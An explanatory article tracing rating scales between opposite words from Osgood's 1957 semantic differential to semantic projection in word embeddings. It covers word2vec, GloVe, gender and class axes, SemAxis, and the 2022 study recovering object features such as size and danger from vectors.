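# Semantic Differentials and Projection in Word Embeddings: Reading Human Knowledge from Vectors

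## Rating scales between opposite words, and words as vectors

A word embedding represents each word as a vector, a list of usually a few hundred numbers. A computer program calculates these numbers from a large body of text, based on which words appear near each other. Words that appear near similar words get similar vectors, so embeddings are useful when a program has to treat "doctor" and "physician" as nearly the same.

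A program can use a 300-number vector for "dolphin" to predict that the word resembles "whale" and "porpoise" and does not much resemble "teacup". But no single number in the vector stands for size, cleverness or danger, so a reader cannot look up whether dolphins are big, clever or dangerous, although the text the program learned from very probably contained the answers. Researchers can recover some of these answers by placing the word on a line between two opposites, such as "small" and "big". Psychologists were already asking people to do this with pencil and paper in the 1950s, and they ran into several of the difficulties that also arise with vectors.

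### The semantic differential

Osgood, Suci and Tannenbaum (1957), in *The Measurement of Meaning*, described a questionnaire called the semantic differential. A person rates a concept, such as "father" or "boulder", on scales that run between opposite adjectives, such as happy and sad, hard and soft, or slow and fast. Each scale has seven positions. The two outermost mean "extremely", the next two "quite", and the next two "slightly". The middle one means that both adjectives fit equally well or that the scale is irrelevant to the concept. The person marks each scale once and works quickly. Even slow college students made about ten judgments a minute.

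Osgood and colleagues saw two problems with asking people what a word means to them instead of giving them rating scales. First, many people find the question hard to answer. In a taste test of ice cream, most could produce little beyond "creamy" and "tasty", yet the same people filled in a sheet of scales quickly and confidently. Second, free descriptions are harder to compare than marks on a set of scales.

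Marks are scored from −3 to +3, with 0 in the middle, and a concept's marks across all the scales form its profile. Osgood and colleagues supposed a "semantic space" in which every scale is a straight line through a common origin and every concept is a point. The point's direction from the origin gives the quality of the meaning, and its distance from the origin gives the intensity. A perpendicular dropped from the point to a scale's line meets the line at the concept's rating on that scale. Work on word embeddings uses this operation, called orthogonal projection, almost unchanged.

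### Evaluation, Potency and Activity

People tend to match one pair of opposites with another. The scales grew out of earlier research on people who see shapes and colours when they hear music, and in one of those studies 96 per cent of a group of ordinary students matched "loud" with "large" rather than "small". If many scales are nearly parallel in this way, a few directions should be enough to replace fifty scales.

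Osgood and colleagues needed a sample of adjectives that did not depend on their own hunches, so they read 40 nouns to about 200 undergraduates, who wrote down the first adjective that came to mind for each. The researchers made 50 scales from the most frequent adjectives and a few they added for the senses. Another 100 students then rated 20 concepts on every scale, including "lady", "sin", "tornado", "God" and "feather", which gave 2,000 ratings per scale. The researchers correlated every scale with every other and applied factor analysis, which looks for a small number of underlying directions that can approximately reproduce all the correlations. A scale's loading on a factor is its correlation with that factor, and the square of the loading is the share of the scale's variation that the factor explains.

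Three factors stood out. The scales that loaded heavily on the first were good–bad, with a loading of 0.88, beautiful–ugly, kind–cruel and honest–dishonest, and the researchers named it Evaluation. The second, Potency, included strong–weak, large–small and heavy–light, and the third, Activity, included fast–slow and active–passive. Evaluation explained 33.8 per cent of the total variation in the ratings, Potency 7.6 per cent and Activity 6.2 per cent. The researchers stopped there because a fourth factor explained less than 2 per cent and they could not interpret it. Together, the three factors explained nearly half of the variation in 100 students' ratings of 20 very different things, and some of the remaining variation came from inconsistency in the ratings.

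Evaluation dominates partly because of how the adjectives were sampled. "Good" and "bad" appeared more than twice as often as any other adjective in the first step, and nearly half of the 50 most common adjectives expressed praise or blame. Osgood and colleagues saw the problem and ran two further studies. In one, 40 students matched pairs of opposites with each other instead of rating concepts (does "sharp" go with "relaxed" or with "tense"?). The correlation between the old and new loadings was 0.97 for Evaluation, 0.68 for Activity and only 0.45 for Potency, even though the researchers had rotated the new axes to fit the old ones as closely as possible. In the other study, they drew 289 pairs of opposites from *Roget's Thesaurus* and cut them to 76, partly because the university's computer could not handle more. The same three factors were again the largest, followed by some smaller, less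 certain ones that the researchers tentatively called stability, tautness, novelty and receptivity.

The thesaurus study also showed that the three factors miss some physical properties, including ones a person would want to know about a dolphin, for example. Even the eight factors that the researchers extracted together explained less than a tenth of the variation on scales such as large–small, near–far and wet–dry.

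A scale's meaning can also change depending on what is being rated. Students were likely to use large–small literally when they rated "boulder" and "ant", but they could apply it to "sin" only figuratively. For most concepts "high" went with "good", but when trained Navy sonar operators rated underwater sounds, "low" went with "pleasant", presumably because the word now referred to pitch.

Osgood spent much of the next two decades testing whether the three factors were peculiar to American students. He and colleagues abroad collected ratings of more than 600 concepts in some thirty communities, including ones in Japan, Thailand, Iran, Turkey, Finland and Mexico. Evaluation, Potency and Activity appeared repeatedly, both when the researchers analysed each community separately and when they pooled the data. The result is impressive, but it concerns only the dimensions along which people's reactions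 vary. Two communities can share all three and still disagree about where a given concept falls on them.

### Connotation and reference

The scores below come from a single person in the 1957 book. Each is the middle value of that person's marks on three scales.

| Concept | Evaluation | Potency | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| hero | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| success | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| virility | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| quicksand | −3 | 3 | −3 |
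| white rose buds | 3 | −3 | −3 |
| sleep | 2 | 0 | −2 |

Osgood and colleagues measured the difference in meaning between two concepts as the straight-line distance between them, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in their factor scores. Quicksand and white rose buds differ by 6 on Evaluation, 6 on Potency and 0 on Activity, so their distance is the square root of 36 + 36 + 0, or about 8.5. The distance is about 1.4 between "hero" and "success", and zero between "success" and "virility".

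That zero illustrates the main objection to the method, since nobody thinks "success" and "virility" mean the same thing. Philosophers and linguists told the researchers that the scales captured only a word's connotation, the feelings and associations that come with it, and not its reference, the things it picks out. One person may find thunder exciting and another may find it terrifying, so their profiles will differ even though both are talking about thunder. Conversely, "hero", "success", "nurse" and "sincere" have much the same profile, so no one could work back from the profile to the word.

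Osgood and colleagues answered the two halves of the objection separately. I think their answer to the first half was correct but incomplete.

They imagined a boy who is red-green colour-blind and allergic to apples. He learns from his father to call the right objects "apple" and "red", and the two understand each other, although the boy would rate "apple" very differently from his father on the scales. People can therefore agree on what a word refers to without having similar reactions to it, and a difference between their profiles does not prove that the questionnaire is faulty.

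In their second answer, the researchers conceded more than in the first, accepting that three scores do not identify a meaning. They thought that adding scales until every pair of words differed on at least one would never end. They held instead that the reaction the scales measure is only one of the things that determine which word a speaker uses, and that the surrounding words also matter. For example, after "The villain was vanquished by the", a speaker will choose "hero" over "success", however similar the two profiles are. On this view, the finer distinctions depend on habits of usage.

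### Meaning from the company of words

Some linguists had proposed starting from those habits. Osgood and colleagues quote Martin Joos, who in 1950 defined the linguist's meaning of a morpheme (the smallest meaningful unit of a language) as "the set of conditional probabilities of its occurrence in context with all other morphemes". They add that the practical difficulties would be immense, as they were on a computer that could factor at most 76 variables.

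The idea behind Joos's definition is now called the distributional hypothesis, which holds that words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Someone who reads that the vet weighed the *brillet*, and that the *brillet* slept in its basket and chewed a slipper, will form a fair idea of what a brillet is. A program can do something similar by building a table with a row for every word and a column for every possible neighbour, and counting in each cell how often the two occur within a few words of each other. Similar words will have similar rows. For a vocabulary of 100,000 words, the table has ten billion cells, nearly all of them empty. An embedding compresses each row into a few hundred numbers.

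The squeezing relies on a little arithmetic, which two-number vectors are enough to show. Suppose that "dolphin" is (4, 3), "shark" is (3, 4) and "teacup" is (−3, 4); the numbers are invented. The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, here 5 in all three cases. The dot product of two vectors is what one gets by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up:

- dolphin · shark = 4 × 3 + 3 × 4 = 24
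- dolphin · teacup = 4 × (−3) + 3 × 4 = 0

The cosine of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. For "dolphin" and "shark" it is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96, and for "dolphin" and "teacup" it is 0. A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction, 0 that they are at right angles, and −1 that they point in opposite directions. Doubling "shark" to (6, 8) doubles its dot product with "dolphin" to 48 but leaves the cosine at 0.96, because the cosine does not depend on length.

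Ignoring vector length would be a serious loss with rating scales, where distance from the origin represents intensity. A concept rated slightly good, strong and active would have a cosine of 1 with one rated extremely good, strong and active. Osgood and colleagues rejected the correlation coefficient for a similar reason, because profiles for "love" and "hate" that rose and fell together would correlate perfectly even if their ratings were far apart. In embeddings, a vector's length depends partly on how often the word occurs, so most researchers are willing to ignore it.

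Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google released word2vec, the program that made embeddings popular, in 2013. In its best-known version every word has two vectors, one for when it is the word in focus and one for when it is a neighbour, and both start out random. The program moves through the text with a window of a few words on either side. Whenever it meets a real pair, say "dolphin" with "sea" close by, it adjusts the two vectors slightly so that their dot product rises. It also draws a few neighbours at random, say "invoice", and adjusts those vectors so that the dot product falls. Behind the adjustments is a guess about whether a pair is real. If *w* is the vector of the word and *c* that of the neighbour, the guessed probability is

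1 / (1 + e^(−*w* · *c*)),

which is one half for a dot product of 0 and about 0.95 for a dot product of 3. "Dolphin" and "porpoise" need never occur together. They have many neighbours in common, and after billions of small adjustments those neighbours have pulled the two vectors in the same direction.

GloVe, which Jeffrey Pennington, Richard Socher and Christopher Manning at Stanford published in 2014, does the counting first. If *X* is the number of times that a word and a neighbour occur near each other in the whole text, GloVe looks for vectors such that

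*w* · *c* + *b* + *b′* ≈ log *X*,

where *b* and *b′* are one extra number for the word and one for the neighbour, which allow for the fact that some words are common everywhere. Very rare pairs carry less weight in the fit, and beyond a certain count additional occurrences add no more. Subtracting the equation for one word from the equation for another has a useful consequence. Apart from a constant, the difference between the two words' vectors, multiplied with a neighbour's vector, gives the logarithm of how much more often that neighbour accompanies the first word than the second. The difference between "big" and "small" is therefore itself a record of which company tells the two apart.

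Both programs give a word one vector whatever sentence it stands in, and researchers call such embeddings static.

### One number for similarity

The cosine between two word vectors is a single number, but people compare things in more than one way. A dolphin and a large shark are close in size but differ greatly in how dangerous they are to a swimmer, so no single value for "dolphin" and "shark" can be right for both size and danger. Opposites such as "hot" and "cold" tend to have similar vectors because they occur with the same words for weather, drinks and taps, even though they are at opposite ends of the temperature scale.

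The distance that Osgood and colleagues used has the same defect, but one can break it down into differences on the three scores. Quicksand and white rose buds are 8.5 apart, and their scores show that the gap comes entirely from Evaluation and Potency. The 300 coordinates of an embedding do not allow such a breakdown, and longer training would not help. Word2vec and GloVe fit the text through dot products, which stay the same if one rotates all the vectors together. Every rotated version fits the text equally well, so training does not tie size to any particular coordinate. If an embedding holds information about size, it most likely lies along a direction that combines many coordinates, and finding that direction requires outside information. The adjectives at the ends of the old rating scales can provide it, since "small" and "big" have vectors too.

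## Axes drawn between opposite words, 2013 to 2019

Subtracting the vector for "small" from the vector for "big" gives a vector that points from "small" towards "big". Researchers became interested in such differences after Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) reported, in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, that subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector very close to "queen". They concluded that each relation between words has its own offset, so the difference between a male word and its female counterpart is about the same for every such pair.

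The finding is slightly less tidy than it sounds. Programs that solve such puzzles normally exclude the three words in the question, because otherwise the nearest vector is often "king" itself. But the equation can be rearranged:

*king* − *queen* ≈ *man* − *woman*

The two differences are nearly parallel, which suggests that the embedding has a direction for gender. An analogy uses that direction to find one missing word, but every other word in the vocabulary also has a position along it, including words that are not male or female by definition.

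### The gender direction

In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) projected occupations onto the line from "he" to "she" in a 300-dimensional word2vec embedding that Google had trained on news articles. "Homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" were at the female extreme, and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" at the male one. Ten American crowd workers judged whether each occupation was stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral. Their judgements and the projections had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.51.

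They called that a strong correlation, though "moderate" seems more accurate. When they repeated the projection in a GloVe embedding trained on web pages, the two embeddings' rankings of the occupations correlated at 0.81. That is considerably higher than the news embedding's correlation with the crowd's judgments, so a result that recurs in a second embedding may still be wrong about what people think.

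Counting how often words appear together can give a different result. "Male nurse" is several times more common in text than "female nurse", because writers tend to mention a nurse's sex when they think it will surprise the reader, so a simple count would suggest that nursing is a male occupation. The embedding still puts "nurse" nearer to "she", because training uses all the contexts in which each word appears, not only the phrases where the words appear together.

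An axis based on a single pair of words can be unreliable because words have several uses. "Man", for example, can also mean people in general, serve as a verb ("man the station") or be an exclamation. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore collected ten pairs, including she–he, daughter–son and Mary–John, and tested each one on words that crowd workers had supplied. Assigning each word to the nearer member of the pair gave the right gender for 75 to 93 per cent of words gendered by definition, such as "waitress", and 75 to 91 per cent of words gendered only by stereotype, such as "sewing".

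The ten differences were not parallel. The researchers gave three reasons: the pairs carry different stereotypes, some words have extra senses ("grandfather," unlike "grandmother," can also mean to exempt someone from a new rule), and word counts in any finite text are partly random. To find a common direction, they used principal component analysis, which finds the direction that accounts for the most variation in a set of vectors. One direction accounted for most of the variation in the ten differences, far more than for ten random vectors, and they took it as the gender direction.

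The researchers wanted to remove gender from words that ought to be neutral, by subtracting the part of each vector that lies along the gender direction. They also found that an axis meant to measure one contrast can pick up another, which the arithmetic does not prevent. On an axis from "football" to "softball", "receptionist" and "waitress" were among the occupations nearest the softball end, because the axis was also partly one between men and women. They estimated that gender accounted for 67 per cent of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball".

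### From seed words to a score

The procedure that became standard is simpler than principal component analysis. Erk and Apidianaki (2024), in *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments*, describe it as follows:

1. Choose several pairs of opposite seed words. An axis for danger might use "dangerous", "deadly" and "threatening" at one end and "safe", "harmless" and "calm" at the other.
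2. Subtract one vector from the other in each pair. Each difference is a first estimate of the axis, but the estimates can vary a lot.
3. Average the differences to get a steadier estimate, *d*.
4. Project the vector *a* of the word of interest onto the axis. Its score is

(*a* · *d*) / |*d*|,

where |*d*| is the length of *d*.

In an invented embedding with three numbers per word, "big" might be (2, 1, 3) and "small" might be (0, 1, 3). The axis from this single pair is (2, 0, 0), which has length 2.

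| Word | Vector | Dot product with "big" | Dot product with "small" | Score on the axis | Cosine with the axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mouse | (−1, 3, 3) | 10 | 12 | −1 | −0.23 |
| elephant | (2, 0, 1) | 7 | 3 | 2 | 0.89 |
| whale | (3, 4, 12) | 46 | 40 | 3 | 0.23 |

The mouse has a higher dot product with "big" than the elephant does, 10 to 7. Its high value comes from the second and third numbers, which are the same for "big" and "small". Those numbers might reflect that both words are common adjectives, or that both appear in children's stories about animals. Subtracting "small" from "big" removes whatever the two seed words share. A word's score on the resulting axis is its dot product with "big" minus its dot product with "small", divided by the length of the axis. Before the division, the difference is -2 for the mouse and 4 for the elephant.

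If the cosine replaces the dot product, the one-ended version correctly ranks the elephant as bigger than the mouse, with cosines to "big" of 0.837 and 0.61. But it also ranks the word "small" as slightly bigger than the elephant, with a cosine of 0.845. Researchers have since used human ratings to test how much the second pole helps with real embeddings.

The cosine with the full axis is the projection divided by the length of the word's own vector, so the two measures can rank words differently. The whale is ahead of the elephant by projection, 3 to 2, but well behind it by cosine, because most of the whale's long vector points in directions other than the axis. Only words on the same side of zero can swap places, since dividing by a length never changes a sign. Scaling every word vector to length 1 before projecting has the same effect as using the cosine. Scaling the finished axis does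 not change the ranking, because it multiplies every score by the same number.

With several seed pairs, scaling each difference to length 1 before averaging keeps pairs whose words are far apart from counting for more. Suppose that "huge" minus "tiny" is (4, 3, 0), which has length 5. The plain average with (2, 0, 0) is (3, 1.5, 0), whereas the average of the scaled differences is (0.9, 0.3, 0). If "horse" is (0, 5, 1), its dot product is higher than the elephant's on the first axis (7.5 against 6) but lower on the second (1.5 against 1.8). If one instead scales the seed words themselves, the numbers that "big" and "small" share no longer cancel exactly, because their vectors have different lengths here.

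A score of zero need not be neutral. In the example, "small" scores 0 and "big" scores 2, so the point halfway between them is 1. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that "male" and "female" both fall on the female side of the gender direction in the news embedding, though "female" is further along. It is safer to compare words' scores with each other than to rely on the sign of a score.

### SemAxis

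An, Kwak and Ahn (2018), in *SemAxis*, built many axes to compare how different communities use the same words. "Soft", for example, is more likely to be a criticism in a discussion of sport than in one of toy animals, and a fixed dictionary of positive and negative words misses this difference.

The researchers took their seed pairs of opposites from ConceptNet, a public database of relations between concepts. Crowd workers rejected pairs such as "5" and "3", and the researchers removed near-duplicates so that "empower" would not be paired with both "prohibit" and "forbid". This left 732 pairs, including "respectful"/"disrespectful" and "loose"/"monogamous".

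An and colleagues built an axis from several seed words at each pole by averaging the vectors at each pole and subtracting one average from the other. When both poles have the same number of words, this gives the same axis as pairing the words and averaging the differences between their vectors, so it doesn't matter whether "happy" is paired with "sad" or "bad". A word's score is the cosine similarity between its vector and the axis.

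The 732 axes were nearly perpendicular to one another on average. The average absolute cosine between pairs was 0.062, compared with about 0.046 for random directions in 300 dimensions. This looks very unlike the old rating scales, where three factors explained nearly half of the variation. An and colleagues took the low value as a sign that the axes cover many distinct meanings. That is probably part of the reason, but each axis in this list comes from just two words, and the peculiarities of those words would also make the axes differ.

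They tested the axis from negative to positive against human judgement. They used the Google News embedding, trained on about 100 billion words, and ten seeds at each end, including "good", "lovely" and "happy" against "bad", "horrible" and "unhappy". They compared the scores with the General Inquirer, an old dictionary of positive and negative words, and with people's ratings of how pleasant words are. A randomly chosen positive word outscored a randomly chosen negative one 92.2 per cent of the time, compared with 91.0 per cent for the best competing method, which was more complicated. Kendall's tau, the share of word pairs in the same order as the human ratings minus the share in the opposite order, was 0.48. If ties are ignored, about 74 per cent of pairs were in the right order. With an embedding trained on Twitter and matching seeds, tau was 0.57, or about 79 per cent.

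The choice of seed words mattered a great deal. An axis from "bad" to "good" alone scored 92.4 per cent, slightly better than all twenty words together, but one from "evil" to "happy" scored only 67.2 per cent.

An and colleagues argued that the result should carry over to the other axes, because they had built every axis in the same way. This seems optimistic, since praise and blame made up the strongest factor in the questionnaires of the 1950s, and a method that finds that factor may still miss the axis between "exogenous" and "endogenous".

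### The Geometry of Culture

Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2018), in *The Geometry of Culture*, a preprint whose journal version appeared in 2019, tested axes for gender, class and race. In a survey much like a semantic differential, they asked 398 Americans on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to rate 59 items from 0 to 100 on each of the three scales. For example, respondents rated how feminine or masculine a steak is. The other items included occupations, clothes, sports, vehicles, kinds of music and first names. The researchers weighted the answers to match the population more closely in race, education and sex, then averaged them for each item.

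The gender axis averaged ten pairs, such as man–woman, his–hers and masculine–feminine. The class axis used eight, including rich–poor, affluence–poverty and luxury–cheap, and the race axis used six, including black–white and African–European. The researchers had scaled every word vector to length 1, so projections and cosines gave the same rankings. The table shows how the words' projections correlated with the survey averages in four embeddings.

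| Embedding and text | Gender | Class | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec, Google News | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| GloVe, web pages | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| fastText, Wikipedia | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| word2vec, Google Books | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.17 |

The gender axis performed well on every text. Results for the race axis varied widely between texts, and the correlation of 0.17 for Google Books is too low to distinguish from zero with 56 items. Kozlowski and colleagues suggested that technical and scientific books contain few of the relevant associations. They had also converted the Google Books text to lower case, which left only four word pairs to define the race axis.

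They offered several explanations for the middling results on class. Survey respondents disagreed more about class than about gender, the writers of the texts may have disagreed too, and the seed words may have been poor. The last explanation deserves some weight because pairs such as expensive–inexpensive and luxury–cheap concern prices, while the survey asked about the working class and the upper class. An item's price does not always match the class people associate it with.

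The researchers also counted how often the news embedding put two words in the right order, using only pairs on which the survey showed a clear difference. It was right for 84 per cent of pairs on gender, 71 per cent on class and 64 per cent on race. Accuracy varied widely by kind of item. The embedding ordered every such pair of first names correctly by race and every pair of music genres correctly by class. For occupations, it ordered 53 per cent of pairs correctly by class and 36 per cent by race, where chance would give 50. Kozlowski and colleagues pointed out that the method works better where associations are strong. First names differed widely in their racial associations, while clothes hardly differed, and the embedding ordered only 52 per cent of clothing pairs correctly. The researchers did not separately explain the results for occupations.

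An embedding that agrees with a survey matches people's opinions, which may be wrong. Techno music began with Black artists in Detroit in the 1980s, but both the survey respondents and the news embedding placed it towards the white end of the race axis. The embedding reproduced the common association, which would mislead someone using it to learn the history of techno.

Each axis captures only a small part of what the vectors contain. In the news embedding, gender explained 0.57 per cent of the variation among all word vectors, race 0.48 and class 0.47. These figures are only slightly above the 0.33 per cent that a random direction in 300 dimensions would explain on average. Even the best possible direction explained only 3.65 per cent. Kozlowski and colleagues concluded that no three dimensions, Osgood's included, could summarise such a space without losing most of it. These percentages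 are not quite comparable with Osgood's, however, because Osgood and colleagues were explaining people's marks on a limited set of adjective scales, whereas word vectors also reflect grammar, topic and anything else that affects a word's neighbours.

Unlike questionnaires, the method can be applied to texts whose writers have died. Kozlowski and colleagues trained separate embeddings on American and British books from 1890 to 1910 and compared the class axis with axes made from 1,775 pairs of opposites. In the American books, the axes nearest to rich–poor were strong–weak and fortunate–unfortunate, each with a cosine of about 0.29. In the British books, employed–unemployed was among the nearest. To check whether such results depended on a few books, they divided the text into 20 parts, trained an embedding on each, and measured how much the cosines varied.

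### Why a difference should carry meaning

Differences between word vectors are systematically related to the text, so these results need not be a coincidence. GloVe's equation has such a relation built in, and *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (Levy and Goldberg, 2014) derived one for word2vec.

Suppose that a text contains a million word–neighbour pairs. "Dolphin" is the word in 1,000 of them, "sea" is the neighbour in 2,000, and the two occur together 40 times. If words were paired at random, they would occur together 1,000 × 2,000 / 1,000,000 = 2 times. If word2vec draws five fake pairs at random for every real one, training will include about 10 fake pairs of "dolphin" and "sea" alongside the 40 real ones. The best estimate of the probability that such a pair is real is therefore 40/50, or 0.8. The program gives this probability when *w* · *c* is the natural logarithm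 of 40/10, or about 1.39.

In general, if *k* is the number of fake pairs per real pair, the best value is

*w* · *c* = log [ *P*(*w*, *c*) / (*P*(*w*) *P*(*c*)) ] − log *k*.

The first term on the right is the pointwise mutual information, or PMI, which linguists had used long before word2vec. It measures how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict. In the example it is log 20, or about 3. GloVe fits nearly the same quantity. According to *Why So Down?* (2019), the extra number that GloVe fits for each word closely follows the logarithm of the word's frequency, and subtracting such terms from the logarithm of a co-occurrence count gives roughly PMI.

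Subtracting the equation for "small" from the one for "big" gives the same kind of result as with GloVe, but without the leftover constant:

(*big* − *small*) · *c* = log [ *P*(*c* | *big*) / *P*(*c* | *small*) ].

The right-hand side is positive for neighbours more strongly associated with "big", negative for those more strongly associated with "small", and zero for those equally associated with both.

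The derivation has two gaps. The first is that it assumes the vectors are long enough to give every pair its ideal dot product, which could require as many numbers per word as there are words in the vocabulary. Levy and Goldberg trained vectors on Wikipedia with a vocabulary of 189,533 words. With five fake pairs per real one, vectors of 100 numbers missed the best possible value of the training objective by 39 per cent, and vectors of 1,000 numbers missed it by 7 per cent. The second gap is that training allows larger errors on rare pairs than on common ones. *Word Embedding Algorithms as Generalized Low Rank Models and their Canonical Form* (2019) derives the same matrix of shifted PMI values without assuming long vectors, which shows that this is the matrix short vectors approximate.

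The other gap matters more for semantic projection. In the equation, *c* is a neighbour vector, from the second of the two sets of vectors that word2vec learns. But researchers score an elephant by multiplying the axis by the *word* vector for "elephant", and the equation doesn't cover products of two word vectors. Training plausibly gives similar words a large dot product, but Levy and Goldberg wrote that they knew of no formal proof of this.

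Word2vec's training method suggests why projection still works. Training changes a word's vector only by adding or subtracting multiples of neighbour vectors, so the finished vector for "elephant" is roughly a weighted sum of neighbour vectors, with positive weights for the words that really occur near "elephant". Taking the dot product of this vector with the axis gives a weighted sum of the log ratios above. "Elephant" will score high if its usual neighbours go with "big" more than with "small". This is only a sketch, because the neighbour vectors also move during training, but it explains how a word can have a sensible size score even if nothing in the text describes it as big or small.

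The vector difference between two words need not match the difference between another pair with the same contrast. For Mikolov's offsets to be parallel, the ratio of any neighbouring word's probability near "king" to its probability near "queen" must equal the corresponding ratio for "man" and "woman". *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reason why this should be roughly true.

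Korchinski and colleagues model every word as a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as feminine or not and royal or not. Each attribute multiplies the chance that two words occur together by some factor, regardless of the other attributes. If "dress" is three times as likely to appear beside a feminine word as beside a masculine one, that ratio holds both for "queen" and "king" and for "woman" and "man". Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each attribute adds its own fixed amount to the PMI. They prove that the best embedding of the resulting PMI table has a fixed step for each attribute, so *king* − *man* + *woman* equals *queen* exactly, and that *d* attributes need at most *d* + 1 dimensions.

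Without the logarithm, combinations of attributes, such as being both feminine and royal, get their own directions as the number of dimensions grows, and these distort the parallelograms. In a test using Wikipedia co-occurrence counts for 10,000 words and a standard set of 19,544 analogy questions, embeddings built from the logarithms solved more analogies than those built from the raw ratios, and kept their accuracy as the number of dimensions rose.

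The model also explains why analogies between masculine and feminine words still work after researchers delete every co-occurrence of a masculine word with its own feminine counterpart, such as "king" with "queen". In the model, the gender step depends on the whole vocabulary, so deleting a few co-occurrences barely changes it. Earlier theories fit the data less well. Some assumed that meaning spreads evenly in all directions, which would make the main directions of the PMI table equally strong, but their measured strengths vary widely. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) applies related mathematics to models that learn to predict the next word, and finds that concepts emerge there too as the principal components of the training text's statistics.

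Korchinski and colleagues avoid the problem of word-to-word products by giving each word a single vector that serves as both word and context. If these vectors fit PMI exactly, the dot product of "elephant" with the axis from "small" to "big" equals its PMI with "big" minus its PMI with "small". But word2vec learns two sets of vectors, so the model does not provide the proof that Levy and Goldberg lacked.

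Size raises a further difficulty because it is not a yes-or-no attribute. The model can be extended to attributes with more than two values, but the independence of attributes does not by itself guarantee that an attribute's values line up in order. The theory therefore gives good reason to expect a direction that separates big things from small ones, but less reason to expect a horse to fall between a mouse and an elephant.

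## Recovering object features by semantic projection

The axes in those earlier studies mostly concerned people and attitudes, such as gender, class, and praise and blame. In *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022) asked whether the same method recovers facts about ordinary things, such as how big a camel is or how dangerous a tornado is. Their opening example was dolphins and alligators, which are about the same size but differ somewhat in intelligence and greatly in how dangerous they are to people. They scored such words on a separate axis for each feature and called this semantic projection.

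### Fifty-two experiments

The study covered nine categories: animals, clothing, professions, weather, sports, mythological creatures, world cities, American states and first names. Most contained 50 words, but the animal category had only 34. The 17 features included size, speed, wetness, wealth, religiosity and political leaning. The categories and features form 153 combinations, many of which make no sense, such as rating first names from cold to hot. The researchers chose 45 combinations themselves and asked 50 people how likely they would be to describe each category in terms of each feature. They then added the combinations these people rated highest, except for two unclear ones, which brought the total to 56.

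Each experiment had its own group of 25 American crowd workers, who rated every item in one category on one feature by moving a slider between 0 and 100. For size, the ends of the slider were labeled "small, little or tiny" and "large, big or huge". The researchers put each person's ratings on a common scale, so that someone who used only the middle of the slider counted as much as someone who used all of it, and then averaged the ratings across people. They dropped four experiments, including clothing by size and cities by temperature, because the raters hardly agreed with one another. That left 52 experiments.

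The vectors came from a 300-dimensional GloVe embedding trained on 42 billion words of web pages. The researchers built each axis from the same six words that raters saw on the slider, three at each end. They subtracted each word vector at one end from each at the other, averaged the nine differences, and projected the category's words onto the result.

The axes were built without the ratings, so overfitting to the ratings can't explain a match between them and the projections. A program that can choose any weights for 300 numbers can fit the ratings of 50 objects perfectly, even if the vectors contain no information about size. Projection doesn't fit any weights to the ratings, because the seed words fix the direction in advance.

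The nine differences for a feature were not very well aligned. On average, each had a cosine of 0.533 with the mean of the other eight, or an angle of about 58 degrees. Grand and colleagues pointed out that this is still much higher than the average cosine between a difference and the axis for another feature, which was 0.095. But the nine differences are made from only six words, so some of them share a word and agree partly for that reason. The same calculation on six vectors of equal length, all at right angles to each other, would give 4/√88, or about 0.43. The measured 0.533 is above that baseline, but by less than it is above 0.095.

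### The results

Grand and colleagues compared the projections with the average ratings in two ways. The first was the Pearson correlation, which is sensitive to the distances between objects as well as their order and can be inflated by a few extreme objects. The second was pairwise order consistency, the share of all pairs of objects that have the same order in the projections and the ratings, which would be 50 per cent by guessing.

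The median correlation was 0.47 and the median pairwise order consistency was 65 per cent. The correlation was above 0.5 in 25 of the 52 experiments, and both measures were statistically significant in 32. Names by gender had the highest correlation, 0.94. Cities by cost had the lowest, −0.15, and professions by location (indoors or outdoors) had the next lowest, −0.12. Neither is reliably different from zero, so the projections were unrelated to the ratings rather than reversed. The table gives these two correlations as −0.16 and −0.13, following the paper's detailed results.

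| Feature | Correlation with human ratings, by category |
|---|---|
| Gender | names 0.94, professions 0.92, sports 0.85, creatures 0.82, clothing 0.81, animals 0.70 |
| Danger | weather 0.79, creatures 0.72, cities 0.71, animals 0.60, professions 0.45, sports 0.38 |
| Wetness | animals 0.79, weather 0.51 |
| Size | creatures 0.70, animals 0.67, states 0.35, cities 0.14 |
| Wealth | names 0.53, professions 0.53, states 0.52, sports 0.43, clothing 0.37 |
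| Intelligence | names 0.65, sports 0.61, professions 0.47, cities 0.18, states 0.11, animals 0.08 |
| Location | sports 0.65, clothing 0.32, professions −0.13 |
| Valence (good or bad) | creatures 0.64, professions 0.38 |
| Age | names 0.62, clothing 0.56, professions 0.24 |
| Temperature | states 0.57, weather 0.47 |
| Arousal (exciting or dull) | professions 0.52, sports 0.28, cities 0.00 |
| Religiosity | cities 0.46, states −0.11 |
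| Political leaning | states 0.37 |
| Speed | animals 0.36, sports 0.03 |
| Weight | animals 0.07 |
| Cost | states 0.02, clothing −0.09, cities −0.16 |
| Loudness | animals −0.08 |

Gender is an easy feature to recover, as earlier studies had found, but the median correlation would still be 0.44 without its six experiments. Danger and wealth also gave significant results in every category the researchers tried.

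The table shows that projection can recover a visible feature and fail on an abstract one, though one might expect text to carry abstract facts and leave out what people see and hear. The size axis worked for animals and for mythological creatures. The intelligence axis failed for animals, even though the intelligence of dolphins and alligators was one of the study's opening examples.

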